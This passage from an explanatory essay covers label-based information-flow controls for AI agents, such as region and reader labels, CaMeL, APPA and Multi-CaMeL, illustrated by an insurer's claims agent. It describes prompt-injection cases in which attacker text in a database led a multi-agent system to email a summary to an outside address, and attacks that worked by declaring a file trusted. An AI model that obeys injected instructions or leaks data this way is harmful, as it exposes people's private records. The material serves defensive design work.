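Suppose the Lisbon claimant is insured through an employer. The insurer has promised to process the employer's staff records only in Europe, so R(record) = {Europe}. The promise doesn't cover hospital bills, which the insurer can legally send to the United States, so R(bill) = {Europe, US}. A prompt that contains both has R(prompt) = {Europe, US} ∩ {Europe} = {Europe}. The software refuses the call if flex routing is on, because Copilot may then process the prompt in Europe, the United States, Canada or Australia, and allows the call if flex routing is off.

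The model's vendor is therefore a recipient like any other, and whether the check passes depends on the inference regions that vendor offers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's own interface let customers choose only "us" or "global" for inference. Neither would satisfy a {Europe} label, though the same models were available in more regions through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

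Fixed software, rather than a model, should make the comparison. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026) describes agents that negotiate for data sets whose owners set conditions, including where the data may go. A model checked each contract and wrongly approved about 1 percent of those that broke the geographic limits. No data moved, because the provider's own software checked the buyer's credentials against the policy and refused.

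A region label can't express everything in the law. Boston's rule about the Singapore translator depends on who owns the company, so enforcing it would also require an ownership label. Labels don't track totals either, so the insurer would still need its running totals of customers.

### The Munich claim through all the checks

The table follows the honest Lisbon claim. The agent runs in Munich, and each token covers only the current claim. The model's vendor may move inference to the United States at busy times.

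| Step | Identity check | Destination check | Region check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the emailed claim | Passes | Nothing leaves | Passes; the bill gets {Europe, US} |
| 2. Look up the customer in Frankfurt | Passes | Nothing leaves | Passes; the record has {Europe} |
| 3. Send text to the AI model | Passes | Passes: the address is on the allowlist | **Stops**: the prompt has {Europe} |
| 4. Call the US translation service | Passes | Passes: the domain is on the allowlist | Passes for the bill alone; **stops** if the text also draws on the record |
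| 5. Hand over the payment | Passes for €840 | Passes: the finance system is internal | Passes |
| 6. Email the claimant | Passes | Passes: the address is on file | **Stops** if the mail provider is outside Europe |

This claim passes the identity and destination checks, which catch problems such as a program without a valid token or an email to an unlisted address. The region check stops step 3 until the insurer makes the vendor keep inference in Europe. At step 4, if the agent has put the bill and the record into one context, anything it writes has the label {Europe}, and the software refuses the translation. If the bill stays in its own variable, as in CaMeL and FIDES, the agent can send it.

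Suppose the dishonest claimant has a German mail provider and the agent's account covers every customer. The second lookup passes the identity check. The letter passes the destination check because it goes to the address on file, and the region check because it stays in Europe. A reader label stops the letter. Claims staff and the claimant may read the first record, and claims staff and the other customer may read the second, so only claims staff may read a letter that draws on both.

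The reader rule would also block a legitimate letter if the agent had mixed the records of two travellers who shared a room. To avoid this, the agent would have to write each letter only from variables that belong to its recipient.

The payment at step 5 fails a strict integrity check because the amount comes from a bill that an outsider wrote. An adjuster could endorse each amount. To save time, the insurer could instead let the agent use an unendorsed amount if it is a plain number below €500 and the money goes to the account on file. A false bill could still cost €499, so the insurer would need to keep looking for fraud.

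### Wrong labels and growing restrictions

All of these results depend on someone labelling the data correctly when it enters the system. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting one label quietly removes the protection. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. A stricter default would be safer for an insurer, but staff would see more refusals until someone had labelled every tool.

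Even careful labels can be guesses. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. For the region label, someone has to translate each client's contract and each transfer route into a set of regions, and update the set when the contract changes.

Policies need similar upkeep. In CaMeL, each tool has a policy written in Python, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend keeping shared rules, such as "share only within the company", in one place.

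Even correct labels can become too strict, because each new item can only shrink the set of permitted readers or regions. Suppose an agent compares claims from two clients, one whose contract allows processing only in Europe and one whose contract allows it only in the United States. The permitted regions for the result are {Europe} ∩ {US} = ∅, so the software won't let the agent send it anywhere. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this problem label explosion, in which every item ends up with every restriction and the labels no longer distinguish one item from another. Using a model makes this worse, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input influenced an answer.

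Researchers are trying to make the tracking more precise. One approach estimates which inputs affected an answer and ignores the others, which gives less restrictive labels but can miss an input that mattered. In another, *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), the agent opens a temporary branch, reads the untrusted document there and returns only an answer from a fixed list, so the main agent keeps its old label. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* classes this as controlled continuation, meaning ways to finish a task after a rule has blocked it.

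Before running a call, APPA also checks the label the call would produce. Some tools read a confidential file and email it in a single step, so a check on what the agent has already read would come too late. In the developers' own tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agent completed 64 to 91 percent of its tasks.

### Rules for releasing data

An insurer has to release some restricted data to do its job. If the Lisbon claimant uses an American mail provider, the region check stops the closing letter at step 6. The insurer could add a rule that lets the claims system send a templated letter to the customer's address on file, if the employer's contract permits it. The rule is an exception to the label, so the insurer has to trust the software that applies it.

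Removing personal data can also justify a looser label. The financial system in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* removed personal data from the text before sending it to the model, so the residency duty applied only to the components that extracted and redacted the data. The company placed those in the permitted region. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing such rules, points out that changing a label doesn't remove the secret. If the redaction tool misses a diagnosis, the text goes out marked as safe.

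Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent used a release of this kind, in which the agent's plan declared the file trustworthy. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to do this, the attack failed, but so did ordinary tasks that depended on reading a file.

Kolluri and colleagues let a person endorse untrusted data but deliberately leave out a general way to release private data. They argue that the right decision depends on the situation, so a person should approve each call. APPA similarly ties each exception to one exact call, so permission to send a letter to the Lisbon claimant doesn't carry over to the next letter. These limits are sensible, but they bring back some of the approvals that labels were meant to remove.

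### Labels at the next agent's door

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary on Slack. An attacker's text in the database didn't affect the first two programs that ran. But the coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, whose planner treated them as a trusted request. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

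The claims agent in Munich could do the same at step 5 by including text from the hospital bill in its request to the finance agent. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' fix, splits each request into two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries labeled data that the receiving planner can't read. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with Multi-CaMeL.

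This works because one company runs all the agents and the interpreter. The labels could also travel between companies. Microsoft puts them in the metadata of MCP messages and plans to propose a common format to the MCP community. But programs that don't understand the labels can ignore them, and an unprepared supplier's software would. If the insurer sent the bill to the translation company with the label {Europe, US}, the label would not stop that company from passing the text to a subprocessor in India.

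The insurer can still control what happens to the translation. When it comes back, the insurer's software should give it the same permitted readers and regions as the bill and mark it as untrusted, whatever label the translation company attached.
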